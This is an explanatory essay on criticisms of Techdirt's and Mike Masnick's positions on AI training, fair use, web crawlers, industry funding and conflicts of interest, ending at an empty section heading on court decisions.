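# Criticisms of Techdirt's positions on AI policy, and Mike Masnick's replies

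## What Techdirt and Mike Masnick have argued about AI

Techdirt is an American blog about technology policy, copyright and free speech online. Mike Masnick founded it in 1997 and still edits it. His company, Floor64, owns the site. He and Techdirt also run the Copia Institute, a think tank that makes policy games, among other things, and has taken money from technology companies. In August 2026, Masnick wrote on Techdirt that 53,000 of the site's 86,000 posts were his.

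Masnick wrote about copyright before he wrote about AI, and the suspicion of new copyright powers in his AI posts is much older than ChatGPT. In 2011 and 2012 he campaigned against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), two bills that would have helped the Justice Department and copyright owners cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Congress shelved both after mass protests. Yochai Benkler and colleagues later mapped coverage of the debate and ranked Techdirt as the most important professional media site of the whole period.

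In 2019 Masnick published an essay called "Protocols, Not Platforms". Critics were attacking social media companies both for removing too much speech and for removing too little, and he proposed that the companies should no longer decide what to remove. Services would run on open protocols (shared technical rules that anyone can build on, as with email), and users would choose their own filters. The essay prompted Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, to start the project that became the social network Bluesky, whose board Masnick joined in 2024. Much of what he now likes about AI reflects the same preference for tools that individuals control.

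People have long called Masnick a techno-utopian. He rejected the label in *The Eternal October*, a Techdirt post that predates the current argument over AI. He called for optimism about technology without assuming that good outcomes are "inevitable and easy", and he argued that the open internet is valuable because it gives power to individuals, including power against large technology companies.

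### Training, crawlers and fair use

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers using very large collections of text, images or other works. To train a language model, a developer gathers copies of texts, splits them into short fragments and has the model predict each fragment from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, software adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The finished model consists of those numbers and does not contain files of the original texts, although models can sometimes reproduce passages from them. Copyright law applies mainly to the copies the developer makes during this process. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), a reprint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, puts the number of works at billions or even trillions, often taken from the open internet without permission.

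Developers collect much of this material with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. Search engines and the Internet Archive use crawlers too. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit, but compliance is voluntary and the file can't block them. *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (Noble, 2026) describes proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. One would let publishers use robots.txt to object specifically to AI uses of their pages, and these objections could become legally binding in some countries. Another would have crawlers prove their identity cryptographically, so that sites could admit only those they approve. Tori Noble, whose posts Techdirt reprints from the EFF, opposes both, arguing that they are a route to charging for access.

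Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts judge it on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the copier took
- the effect on the market for the original

The first and last fair use factors matter most in the AI cases. Under the first, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. In a May 2025 reprint, Noble argued that training plainly qualifies, since nobody wrote the original works to build a language model. Under the last, the dispute is about what counts as harm. The US Copyright Office, in a draft report Noble was attacking, would include sales an author loses to a mass of similar works made with the model. Noble disagreed because those works are new and do not copy the author's.

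If training is fair use, developers don't need a licence or have to pay for the works they use. The question remains open. Joe Mullin, also of the EFF, wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that some courts had found many training activities fair and others were still considering the issue.

### Masnick's positions

Masnick thinks that learning from published work should stay free. In April 2024, he wrote on Techdirt that it is wrong to call AI a "plagiarism machine" or to claim that training is nothing but mass infringement. He applies the same view to his own writing, and when a Techdirt commenter asked in February 2026 whether it would be rude to have an AI imitate it, he said that was fine with him. He also wants the web to stay open to automated tools, as he argued in September 2025 in Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*.

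Techdirt also opposes using copyright here on speech and competition grounds. Its *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool* treats fair use as a fundamental speech right and warns that creators who expect copyright to protect them are "in for a world of hurt". The competition argument, made most fully in the EFF pieces Techdirt reprinted, is that no developer can find and pay every rightsholder and only the richest companies can afford to license enough material to build a model at all, so a licensing rule would protect those companies from competitors.

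Masnick makes a similar argument about regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that a new federal agency should license "powerful" AI models. Masnick replied the following week in Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. He wrote that established companies often welcome rules once they fear newcomers, because they can afford to comply and small rivals cannot. A leaked Google memo had just argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source models. Licensing would give both companies such an advantage.

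This is an inference about motive, based on interest, and it does not settle whether licensing would be good policy. Masnick partly conceded this, adding that he did not mean there should be "no rules at all". He was less patient with the people he called "AI Doomers". He found their stories of AI killing everyone "fanciful" and a distraction from the harm that badly designed algorithms were already doing.

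Under Joe Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave a government institute early access to their models for basic safety tests. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) rates that policy as "kinda meh" but "hardly ruinous", and Donald Trump's plan for a formal government review, possibly run by intelligence agencies, as far worse. So the blog's opposition to AI regulation varies in degree, from mild for voluntary testing by a standards agency to strong for mandatory approval by officials with wide discretion.

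His fourth position is that AI tools are useful to people who choose them freely. He argued this most fully in a March 2026 Techdirt post about AI and the open web. He recalled that in the 1990s anyone could look at a web page's source code, copy it and build something. Then web design became too technical for amateurs, and social media companies removed the reason to try. Masnick thinks coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software from a plain description) can let amateurs build again. His example was a video conferencing system, since used for staff meetings, that an agent built for him one Saturday while he put up a fence. He argued that restoring the reason to build also requires open protocols, because otherwise people will be building inside platforms controlled by other companies. He accepted that such software can be buggy and insecure, and limited his claim to personal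 tools used only by the person who made them.

### Other voices on the site

Karl Bode's posts are more hostile to AI than Techdirt as a whole. Bode, who started out as a telecoms reporter, wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that most of Meta's AI features were "lazy cack nobody asked for". He added that people were starting to realise AI might never be profitable, and that the industry's spending on data centres was probably a bubble. But he and Masnick agree about archives. When some 340 local news sites began limiting the Internet Archive's access, many because they feared AI companies would take their stories from its collection, Bode objected on Techdirt that the public record would suffer. He granted that some of the publishers had legitimate concerns.

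Glyn Moody covers AI mainly through stories about law and Google. In July 2026 he reported on Techdirt that a Munich court had held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. Moody called for legal clarity and quoted at length the security expert Bruce Schneier, who was content for AI products to disappear if their makers would not take responsibility for their output.

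Techdirt also runs guest posts. Jess Miers, who writes on internet law, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes against predictions of AI catastrophe, have both contributed on AI, and much of the site's detailed argument on copyright comes from the EFF reprints. The views in these pieces shouldn't be attributed to Masnick, but as editor he is responsible for choosing to publish them. In February 2026, a commenter on Techdirt complained that the site was running pro-AI articles by people with ties to right-wing lobby groups. Another commenter asked whether those articles had met the site's standards and was told that the owner had approved them.

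### The posts of June 2026

Two posts Masnick wrote in June 2026 fit badly with the idea that he supports the AI industry uncritically. The first, published on Techdirt on 9 June, was about chief executives who think AI can replace their employees. Over three months, readers had sent him four company-wide emails telling staff to adopt AI at once or look for another job. A few companies had set up leaderboards of who used the most tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. Masnick thought this was about the dumbest possible way to teach anyone, because tokens are easy to waste.

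Masnick borrowed his explanation from Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who argued that a chief executive who builds a working prototype with an AI agent does not see the security review, legal checks and repairs needed to turn it into a product, because other people have always done that work. Masnick concluded that companies need people who know how to use the tools well, and that people forced to use them will never use them well. He also wrote, without giving figures, that most companies blaming AI for large layoffs had simply hired too many people.

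The second post followed on 15 June. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had just shut off its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Trump administration placed them under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees, and since the company could not tell which customers were foreign, it cut off everyone. The order was a response to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that researchers at Amazon had found. Masnick attacked the order for its lack of due process, but he mainly criticized the venture capitalists who had backed Trump partly because they said Biden would suppress powerful AI, and who now defended Trump for doing so or kept quiet. He also criticized Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan for regulating AI days before, which Masnick saw as another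 company asking for protection from competitors.

Later that month, Techdirt's follow-up *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* criticized Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of the most prominent of these investors. It argues that they wanted access to the president more than any particular policy.

The post on export controls is weaker evidence against the charge of cheerleading than its tone suggests. Masnick was rude about investors and Anthropic, but he was also objecting to a government restriction on an AI product, and most AI developers would endorse that objection. The post on chief executives is better evidence. Its advice is to keep the staff and distrust the demonstration, which doesn't help anyone selling AI as a substitute for labour.

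### An editor, not a writer

Masnick has described his own use of AI in enough detail to show what he means by choosing a tool freely. In April 2024 he told Techdirt readers that most uses of generative AI were terrible, especially in journalism, but described one he liked. He wrote his articles himself in Lex, a word processor with built-in AI, then had the AI score each draft from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including the opening, the handling of complexities and the strength of the argument. He barely cared about two of the others, humour and the potential to go viral, but kept them partly to check that the tool would give low marks. He rejected many of its suggestions, and human editors still read the result.

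In February 2026 Masnick tested whether AI could do his writing. He gave it ten favourite articles, a style guide to his prose, a court ruling, the site's earlier coverage of the judge and a long prompt explaining the angle he wanted. He wrote on Techdirt that the result was "decent" but had a poor ending, and he thought fixing it would use up any time saved. Many commenters were still hostile. One said he was selling out for AI, and another called AI a fascist project. Masnick replied that the technology could help people break free of giant companies.

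By August 2026 he had replaced Lex with his own editing tool, which he described on Techdirt. It usually runs on Anthropic's Claude models, though he was trying to move more of the work to a model on his own computer. One component exists only to attack his arguments. A colleague still reviews every piece. Looking back at the February test, he wrote that AI "absolutely could not" produce a passable Techdirt article, a much harsher judgment than he gave at the time.

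Masnick's critics make three main complaints. The first is that technology industry money influences Techdirt's views on AI. The second is that, by opposing paid licences for training and barriers to crawlers, the blog sides with AI companies against the people whose work those companies use. The third, from AI safety advocates, is that it misjudges both the dangers of advanced AI and the legislation meant to contain them, especially SB 1047. Techdirt opposed this 2024 California bill on the largest AI models, and the governor vetoed it.

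## Does industry money explain Techdirt's views?

Most readers can't check a blog's account of a bill or court ruling themselves, so it matters who pays the writer. Techdirt has argued for decades against new rules for internet companies, while Masnick's businesses have taken money from some of those companies and from a trade group that represents them. Critics conclude that readers should discount what he publishes. They don't have to show that a sponsor ordered a post, because a writer may go easier on a sponsor he doesn't want to lose, and companies can make one side of an argument louder by paying people who already agree with them.

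Techdirt and its sponsors have supported some of the same policies. Google's *Transparency* page, which sets out the company's lobbying aims, lists support for fair use and for Section 230, the US law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Masnick has defended both for years.

### Who has paid, and for what

*The Sky Is Rising*, a report Masnick co-wrote and Floor64 released in January 2012, argued that music and other entertainment businesses were still making plenty of money despite online file sharing. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google, sponsored the report. Its conclusion suited technology companies because supporters of SOPA, a bill Congress considered that winter, said piracy was doing great damage to entertainment businesses. Masnick confirmed the sponsorship in August 2012 in *Apparently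 I'm A Google Shill And I Didn't Even Know It*, but did not say how much CCIA paid.

The only payment of known size was about $250,000, which Techdirt accepted in August 2017 to expand its reporting on free speech. At the time, it was fighting a defamation suit from Shiva Ayyadurai after disputing his claim to have invented email. The donors were the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation, the web company Automattic, the investment firm Union Square Ventures and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark.

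A month later, a watchdog called the Google Transparency Project made the most detailed accusation against the Copia Institute. *Google Funds Dozens of Groups Fighting Sex Trafficking Bill* concerned a Senate bill that would have removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly helped sex traffickers. It counted at least 34 Google-funded opponents of the bill and said few of them disclosed the funding. It named Google as one of Copia's earliest corporate supporters, along with the MacArthur Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Copia and another group, Engine Advocacy, had registered a website for the campaign against the bill five days before it was introduced. Copia then signed a letter opposing the bill, and on the day of a Senate hearing Masnick published four Techdirt posts attacking the bill.

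The article says Google "enlisted" these groups, but gives no evidence that Google asked Masnick to do any of this, and no figure for what Copia received. Oracle, which had spent years fighting Google in court, told Fortune in 2016 that it was one of many contributors to the project. Readers who discount Techdirt because of Google's money should also discount this article because of Oracle's, unless they check the claims instead.

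The evidence supports the central claim about Copia. The media reporter Matthew Keys, in *Bluesky appoints Mike Masnick to board of directors*, cites a 2023 *New York Times* profile that said Masnick had accepted money from Google and Yelp through his other ventures. Masnick told the *Times* that sponsors "never have editorial control". Yelp, which has supported Copia, has complained to competition regulators about Google for years, so Copia's sponsors did not all want the same things.

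It is harder to tell whether Google still funds Copia, Techdirt or Floor64. Google's list of funded groups for 2025 includes CCIA, Engine and an industry group called Chamber of Progress, but none of those three. It also omits the EFF, the source of much of Techdirt's copyright argument, although the Google Transparency Project counted the EFF as Google-funded in 2017. The list covers only the groups that get the largest contributions from Google's US policy team, so it would not include a smaller grant or one from another department.

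Google's list is also an unreliable guide to when funding stops. Google removed more than 200 groups in early 2025, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025), which could not establish whether their funding had also stopped. Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* records a complaint from the Future of Music Coalition that Google kept listing the group after its funding ended in 2016. Copia's absence from the list suggests at most that it was not among the policy team's main recipients in 2025.

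Neither the watchdog's reports nor Keys's article names OpenAI, Anthropic or any other specialist AI company as a donor, but none of them was an investigation of AI funding, so they don't rule out such donations. Two of Copia's early backers are now important in AI. Google develops the Gemini models, and Andreessen Horowitz is one of the biggest investors in AI start-ups. But Techdirt attacked Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in June 2026, which seems unlikely if it was trying to keep their firm's money.

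### The court filing of 2012

Commenters had been calling Masnick a Google shill for years before his name appeared in a court document. In August 2012 Judge William Alsup was hearing Oracle's suit against Google over patents and copyrights in Android, Google's phone software. He ordered both companies to name any journalists, bloggers or other commentators they had paid and who had written, or might write, about the case.

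Oracle named Florian Mueller, a blogger it employed as a consultant, and an employee who blogged. Google answered that it had paid nobody to comment, though it gave money to organisations whose employees might have. Alsup told Google it had not tried hard enough, and on 24 August Google filed again, with names. In the section on CCIA, Google said that the group had commissioned studies by Masnick and that he had commented on the case on Techdirt.

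Masnick replied the same day, pointing out that the sponsorship was public. He had announced it in January, and CCIA's logo was on the report's cover. That is a good answer to a charge of concealment, which is what Alsup's order was about, but a weaker answer to a charge of influence. Readers who know about a sponsor still have to guess how much difference it made, and someone who reads a post about copyright years later won't see the cover of a 2012 report.

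He also objected that CCIA was not Google. Its members included Microsoft, eBay, Facebook and Sprint, and he had assumed Oracle was one too, but it had left. Google made the same objection in 2017, after the Campaign for Accountability published a list of academic work with Google funding. Leslie Miller, Google's director of public policy, complained in IBTimes UK's *Is Google paying academics to only research topics it agrees with?* that the list attributed to Google anything CCIA had supported. The watchdog defended its broad approach in Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*, arguing that counting only direct payments would give an incomplete picture of how Google supports research that helps its policy aims.

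Masnick and Google are right that taking money from a trade group doesn't make someone an agent of one of its members. But the wider charge is about the technology industry's influence, and funding from a trade group supports that charge more than funding from a single company would. Masnick called the report "unrelated research". It was unrelated to the Oracle lawsuit, but it did bear on copyright policy.

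Masnick's best-known defence was that his views on patents and copyright had been consistent since before Google existed. Techdirt began in 1997, only about a year before Google. The timing of *The Sky Is Rising* supports him better. He had been writing for some 15 years when CCIA paid for it in 2012, so that money can't explain an opinion he had held since the 1990s.

A trade group could, however, choose Masnick because he already held the view. It would have no reason to commission a report from someone who thinks piracy is ruining musicians. The money doesn't change what the writer believes, but it pays for research and attention for which someone on the other side has to find other funding. His consistency doesn't rule this out, since a sponsor would look for a consistent ally. Readers therefore have reason to be wary of how often they hear an argument, but not to think it is wrong.

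Masnick also said that he regularly criticized Google over patents and copyright. One commenter replied that true shills try to look independent, so their sponsors tolerate some superficial criticism. By that reasoning, even criticism of Google supports the charge, and nothing Masnick wrote could count against it. A more useful test is whether he takes positions that would cost Google money. His 2023 attack on government licensing for AI models passes, since he expected licences to benefit Google, but his defence of unlicensed training does not, because it saves the company money.

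Oracle had also paid Masnick. Together with Intel, it had sponsored a section of Techdirt and a series of webinars, and he thought this gave him a better claim to a place on Oracle's list than on Google's. He still welcomed the jury's patent verdict against Oracle, a former sponsor, which weakens the crudest version of the charge. But by his own account the Oracle deal had nothing to do with patents or copyright, so it was a poor test of whether sponsors affect what he writes about them.

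### Lobbyists, paycheques and a board seat

The same suspicion now extends to Techdirt's writing on AI. A reader commenting on *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web*, Masnick's March 2026 post on coding agents, was "convinced" that Masnick was getting "a fat paycheck from Altman or something". Masnick replied that he wasn't and that he didn't even use OpenAI's products. He said people who assume that anyone who finds AI useful must be paid to say so make all criticism of AI look stupid, and he told the reader to go away.

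Another reader suggested, more plausibly, that Masnick gave AI companies more sympathy than they deserved because they took what they wanted without regard for copyright, which fitted so well with his own views. Unlike secret payments, this explains why he defends training on published work while attacking the industry's investors and the forced adoption of AI in offices. It also fits the dates, since he opposed stronger copyright before any of the companies involved existed.

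The complaint about guest authors is stronger. In 2024, while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, Jess Miers attacked the bill in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. Her author's note listed only her position at the University of Akron's law school. A reader wrote that she "used to work at Chamber of Progress" and was still in "Lobbyist Mode". Chamber of Progress is a technology industry coalition, and Tech Transparency Project's *Google Activates D.C. Influence Machine for Pivotal Supreme Court Case* describes it as backed by Google and run by a former Google policy executive.

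A former job doesn't show that anyone paid for the article, and it doesn't affect whether Miers read the bill correctly. But if the reader was right, the note left out the part of her career most relevant to the subject. When people questioned Masnick's own sponsorship in 2012, he answered that he had disclosed it, and Miers could have said the same if the note had included one more line.

Masnick's seat on Bluesky's board is a bigger conflict than any of the sponsorships, because directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests. When he joined in August 2024, he told Keys that he would disclose the connection when necessary, and that someone else would write or edit stories he clearly shouldn't handle. Keys saw no sign that money had swayed Techdirt's coverage, but thought it would be very hard to avoid at least the appearance of a conflict.

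In March 2026 a commenter accused Masnick of being a rich venture capitalist with money in Bluesky. He replied that he was neither rich nor a venture capitalist, and had invested nothing. He added that Bluesky was not an AI company and that its users were known for disliking AI, so if his board seat biased him, it should bias him against the technology. That same month Bluesky announced Attie, a separate AI app that builds a feed, or even a whole app, from a user's plain-language description of what they want from social media. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, collected replies such as "Cool! How do we block it?" and noted that the company was considering charging a fee.

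In April Masnick defended Bluesky's Attie on Techdirt. He opened the post by disclosing his seat on Bluesky's board and invited readers to apply "whatever size grains of salt" they liked. He also said the seat had got him a more advanced version than most testers had. He had used Attie to build a news page from his Bluesky account and Techdirt's feed. He thought Bluesky had undersold it as a feed generator when it could give people control over their whole experience of social media.

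That is full disclosure, and he had put similar notices on other posts about Bluesky. But in 2024 he had also promised to hand some stories to other people, and a favourable review of a product his own company might charge for looks like one of those stories. The March post on the open web is a clearer lapse, because it recommends the protocol Bluesky runs on and has no such notice in its text. Masnick mentioned the board seat only in the comments, after a reader brought up Bluesky.

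### Switching landlords

Masnick himself raised another kind of dependence in the March post. He was urging people to use tools from big AI companies to escape the big platforms, and he conceded that using OpenAI to get free of Meta would be "just switching landlords".

Masnick first answered that paying customers of AI companies keep more control than social media users, because the companies generally don't train on their data or make money from it. He gave more weight to open models such as Qwen, Kimi and Mistral, which people can download and run on their own hardware. He estimated that these were six months to a year behind the best commercial models and thought them already good enough for personal tools. He was running Qwen at home for some tasks, though it was slower and less capable than the commercial models. He argued that social media had started out decentralized and then fallen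 under the control of a few companies, whereas AI was becoming more decentralized.

This is an odd argument for a paid advocate of the AI companies to make, since customers who followed it could stop needing those companies. It is also stronger than the landlord comparison suggests. A program written by a coding agent keeps running if the agent's maker raises its prices or shuts down, unless the program itself calls the model. The owner loses an easy way to change the program but still has it. Masnick told one reader that his tools were on a machine five feet away from him.

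Several readers said that models like Qwen are not open in the way open-source software is, because users can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and depend on a corporation to release the next one. Another pointed out that investors had put hundreds of billions into AI and would want it back, so the surviving companies would be those that locked customers in. Masnick answered "we shall see", and said that refusing to use the tools now because they might be taken away later only made that outcome more likely.

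Masnick was still far from independent of AI companies in August 2026, when his editing tool ran mostly on Claude. Anthropic's sudden shutdown of two models that June was a good reason to reduce that dependence. A company can't shut down a model that is already on someone's computer, but there is no guarantee that companies will keep giving away new models nearly as good as those they sell.

One long-time reader accepted all of this but still objected, imagining a world where the technology giants had vanished and everyone ran their own AI. People used to put up with shared tools that didn't quite fit, the reader wrote, and the annoyance led them to help others with the same problem and contribute to common projects. Someone whose AI makes the perfect tool on request has no reason to do either. Masnick answered many other comments on the post but not this one.

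## Creators and publishers on AI training and web crawling

Creators say AI companies took their work without asking or paying, and now sell products that compete with them. This complaint does not depend on whether technology companies have sponsored Techdirt. In January 2026 nearly 1,000 artists signed a *New York Times* advertisement calling this "theft — plain and simple". *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026) says the campaign wants companies to negotiate licences with rightsholders. Many creators have sued instead, filing more than 90 copyright lawsuits against AI companies by April 2026, according to *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance* (Noti-Victor and Tang, 2026).

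### The creators' case

David Newhoff has defended copyright on his blog, The Illusion of More, since 2012, and was arguing with Masnick before that. In his early 2025 post *The Copyright War Was Never Just About Copyright*, he recalls that Masnick and others "lectured" him in 2011 for failing to understand creative destruction, the idea that new technology closes old businesses but opens better ones. Newhoff thinks they ignored the cases where destruction came without any creation. He believes the old warning against stifling innovation now serves to push AI forward without public oversight.

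That post criticizes Masnick by name but only touches on AI. When Newhoff writes about training in detail, he criticizes academics, investors and the Chamber of Progress. In one of the posts collected with The Illusion of More's *Things We Don’t Need*, he expects a developer to train a model on millions of works without permission, sell it to companies that will no longer need to hire the works' creators, and promise to defend those companies if the creators sue. He compares this to looting a neighbourhood and then putting up legal barriers against the residents.

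In late 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, told the Copyright Office that training AI on creators' work without consent might be an unfair method of competition, especially if it reduced the value of their existing or future work. Masnick called this "positively ridiculous" in Techdirt's *FTC Gets Fair Use Backwards, Claims It's Somehow Anti-Competitive?*. Three law professors also objected, saying that AI output that copies nobody's work is lawful competition. Newhoff replied to the professors that authors don't compete as carmakers do, because no novelist wants all of every reader's attention and artists thrive alongside other artists.

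This argument only partly works. If authors don't really compete, it is harder to explain how large numbers of machine-made novels would hurt them. Newhoff is more convincing about the effect on the trade, where a new novelist adds one more writer but an AI product may let its customers do without writers.

The copyright lawyer Jacqueline Charlesworth (2025) makes a more technical argument, aimed at the general defence of AI training and not at Techdirt. She disputes the claims that a model learns only facts and patterns, which copyright doesn't cover, and that the finished model makes no use of the works themselves. She argues that models do not learn or reason as people do, and that training stores the works as small fragments. In her view, a model has nothing else to draw on, so its output depends on the material the developer copied.

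If she is right, comparing training to reading fails, because people can read a novel without keeping a usable copy of it. Whether she is right depends largely on what counts as storage. Some models can reproduce passages from their training data, so they must retain at least some of the original expression. That doesn't show that a model holds every work it was trained on, and a court could reasonably treat a memorized news article differently from a novel that had only a slight statistical effect on the model.

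### Techdirt's case against licensing

Masnick has long described training as a kind of reading. He mentions in his FTC post that he and his colleagues had told the Copyright Office that copyright should never block "the right to read". He warned in Techdirt's *An Only Slightly Modest Proposal*, published around April 2024, that compulsory licensing would create a "license to read" and effectively break the open internet.

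Glyn Moody makes the same comparison in Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* (2025), first published on his own site. He was responding to matching front pages that British newspapers had run against a government plan to let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. He wrote that developers had not stolen the material and were simply analysing it.

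Moody also doubts that creators would receive much money. Nobody can tell which works contributed to a particular output, so developers would have to pay according to each work's share of the training data, and each share would be tiny. The money would go in bulk to publishers or to collecting societies, which gather fees for rightsholders. He points to the EU's "link tax" on search engines and news aggregators, and says few countries implemented its rule giving journalists a share.

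In a piece reprinted on Techdirt, the EFF says that Google reportedly paid one record label more than $400 million and that Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 per cent of the company, but that labels often fail to pass such payments on to artists.

These are good reasons to doubt that a licensing law would make many artists better off, but they don't answer the complaint about consent. A reader of Moody's post asked why creators shouldn't be able to refuse if the payment would be a pittance anyway. Another reader, commenting on the EFF piece, argued that if creators have too little bargaining power, the remedy is to give them more. The EFF recommended stronger antitrust enforcement, privacy law and worker protections, but the reader thought none of these would give creators leverage over AI companies. That seems right, because a novelist who doesn't want her books used gains nothing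 from a more competitive market in AI models.

Techdirt's argument that licensing would protect the richest companies is stronger. In the FTC post, Masnick pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney were leading in generative AI while Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple were trying to catch up.

The pro-copyright site Copyhype replies that licences are one cost among many, since collecting and cleaning data on this scale is already expensive. It adds that AI companies prevented a normal licensing market from forming by treating everything as free. The companies Masnick named in 2023 have also grown. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit, so exempting it from licence fees no longer protects a small challenger. Masnick's point still holds for newer companies, though a law could address that by charging only some developers. One Techdirt reader proposed free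 training for models that are open source or non-commercial.

### Masnick and Heer on the open web

In September 2025 Masnick turned from copyright to the technical barriers websites were putting up. An open internet activist had asked him whether AI had changed his mind about openness. He answered on Techdirt that other people had changed theirs. They thought locking down websites would hurt AI companies, he wrote, so they were cheering it on.

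Masnick began with Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and had just launched a way to charge crawlers for access. He admitted that the idea of random cheques from AI companies intrigued him. But developers train models on billions of items, and he thought even Techdirt's 80,000 articles were worth "not very much". He expected Cloudflare, which would collect the fees, to do better than almost any of the sites.

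Cloudflare had also accused Perplexity, an AI search engine, of using disguised crawlers to get around sites' instructions. Its engineers had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, and used robots.txt to tell all crawlers to stay away. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described what was on them. Masnick thought Cloudflare had confused two activities. He accepted that a site might reasonably block a bot collecting pages in bulk to train a model. But if a person asks an AI tool about one page, he argued, the tool does much the same job as a browser.

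Masnick gave his own editing tool the sources for each article so that it could check whether he had described them fairly, but it would not open stories from the *New York Times* and NBC News, even though he wasn't training anything on them. He also worried that sites that got used to blocking software intermediaries might end up blocking the programs that read pages aloud to blind people.

Masnick's other examples were archives. Reddit had started blocking the Internet Archive because it feared AI companies were using the Archive's copies to get content that Reddit wanted to sell them. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose collection of web pages researchers have used for more than a decade, was losing access to large parts of the web because AI companies used the collection too. He predicted that Google, Microsoft and Meta would buy special access to the web and everyone else would go without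 it.

Nick Heer replied the same month in *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer*, on his blog Pixel Envy. He shared Masnick's sadness about a closing web and thought his worry about rich companies buying access was reasonable. But he rejected the contrast between open protocols and gatekeepers, because open protocols often include ways to limit access, and robots.txt is itself an open standard. A site can therefore block some visitors and still be part of the open web.

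Heer blamed AI companies for the publishers' distrust. The companies had taken whatever was publicly available, and Anthropic and Meta had used books from LibGen, a site that hosts many works without permission. Some companies seemed to treat robots.txt as a suggestion. He asked how, after that, a publisher could be confident that a page fetched for one reader wouldn't also end up in a training set.

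The evidence on Perplexity fits both accounts. Cloudflare's test sites were new and unindexed, so Perplexity probably fetched them after it was asked about them, as Masnick described. But when Heer tested it on blocked sites in 2024, the summaries were hours or days out of date, which suggests stored copies. Perplexity's chief executive blamed another company's crawler and denied wrongdoing. Publishers would struggle to tell live fetches from crawling by watching their own traffic, and several of Masnick's readers said AI companies exploit this by passing off crawlers as ordinary users. His distinction makes sense in principle, but publishers can't apply it without trusting the companies to label their traffic honestly.

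It is also unclear whether fetching a page at a user's request is legally safer than training on it. Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who thinks training is generally fair use, told the US Senate that scraping news sites in real time to produce summaries might not be. He thought such summaries were not very transformative and significantly reduced the value of the reporting. This objection applies less to Masnick's own example than to most, because a tool that checks his draft against an article he has already read doesn't replace a visit to the newspaper, while a tool that answers "what happened today?" might.

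### The plan to fund journalists

Masnick ended the September post by calling for new business models, better attribution and "novel approaches to creator compensation", but described none. Heer therefore went back to the one concrete idea Masnick had published, in the 2024 *Modest Proposal* post.

AI companies were reportedly running out of good text, and newspapers were laying off journalists. Masnick proposed that AI companies set up funds to pay for new reporting. Journalists could apply to several funds at once and would publish regularly on the open web. The companies could check the quality of the writing but would have no say over its subject or content. In return for the funding, they could train on the articles. He stressed that the money would pay for future work and would not license past work.

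Heer thought the new articles would be "so insubstantial as to be worthless" compared with the millions of websites, videos and books that developers already use for training. If 80,000 articles are worth very little to a developer, one journalist's output is worth almost nothing, and companies that are used to taking billions of items for free have no reason to start paying.

Masnick had anticipated some of this, conceding in 2024 that it was "unclear if this would create enough to matter". His argument was about scarce, well-written new text, which could be worth more per article than the average web page. But Heer didn't mention that companies could use the articles without paying into the fund, because the articles would be free online and Masnick believes anyone may train on what is free online. The plan therefore depends on companies paying voluntarily.

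Masnick has kept looking for alternatives. In December 2025 the Techdirt podcast discussed whether news publishers could serve AI companies through an API, which lets programs request content.

### The load on small sites

Most of the angry comments under the September post were about servers, not copyright. One website owner said months of scraping had reduced the site's hardware to "skin and bones", and that the scrapers tried to look like normal users. The owner had banned many crawlers and made visitors from some providers and entire countries prove they were human. Another reader had replaced a working server with one that cost three times as much, and said crawlers used up the extra capacity within months. A web designer said a client's online shop with 40,000 products kept going offline under bot traffic and was now out of business.

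One reader, whom a bot check had blocked from a software site, doubted the traffic figures and suspected that many sites were just inefficient. Commenters' stories are hard to verify, but people running different kinds of site described the same disguised traffic and rising costs.

Masnick wrote that he stood by the piece. When a reader asked how he would feel if crawlers overwhelmed his own site and he had to pay for it, he answered, "I run THIS website". He said that floods of traffic had sometimes disrupted Techdirt, and that it had found ways to block them and move on. He denied telling site owners to put up with such traffic, and called most of the same reader's account of AI companies' conduct untrue or misleading. Another reader asked which parts he meant, but got no answer.

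Masnick's denial is fair, because the post says Techdirt welcomes AI crawlers "so long as they don't take down our servers". But many of his readers were telling him that crawlers had already taken down theirs. Blocking a flood of crawler traffic is also harder for a volunteer than for an established publication, and hardest when the crawlers pretend to be people. He was right that heavy-handed blocking would hurt archives, as happened when local news sites limited the Internet Archive's access, but he had much less to offer site owners who could not pay their next hosting bill.

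### What the courts have decided

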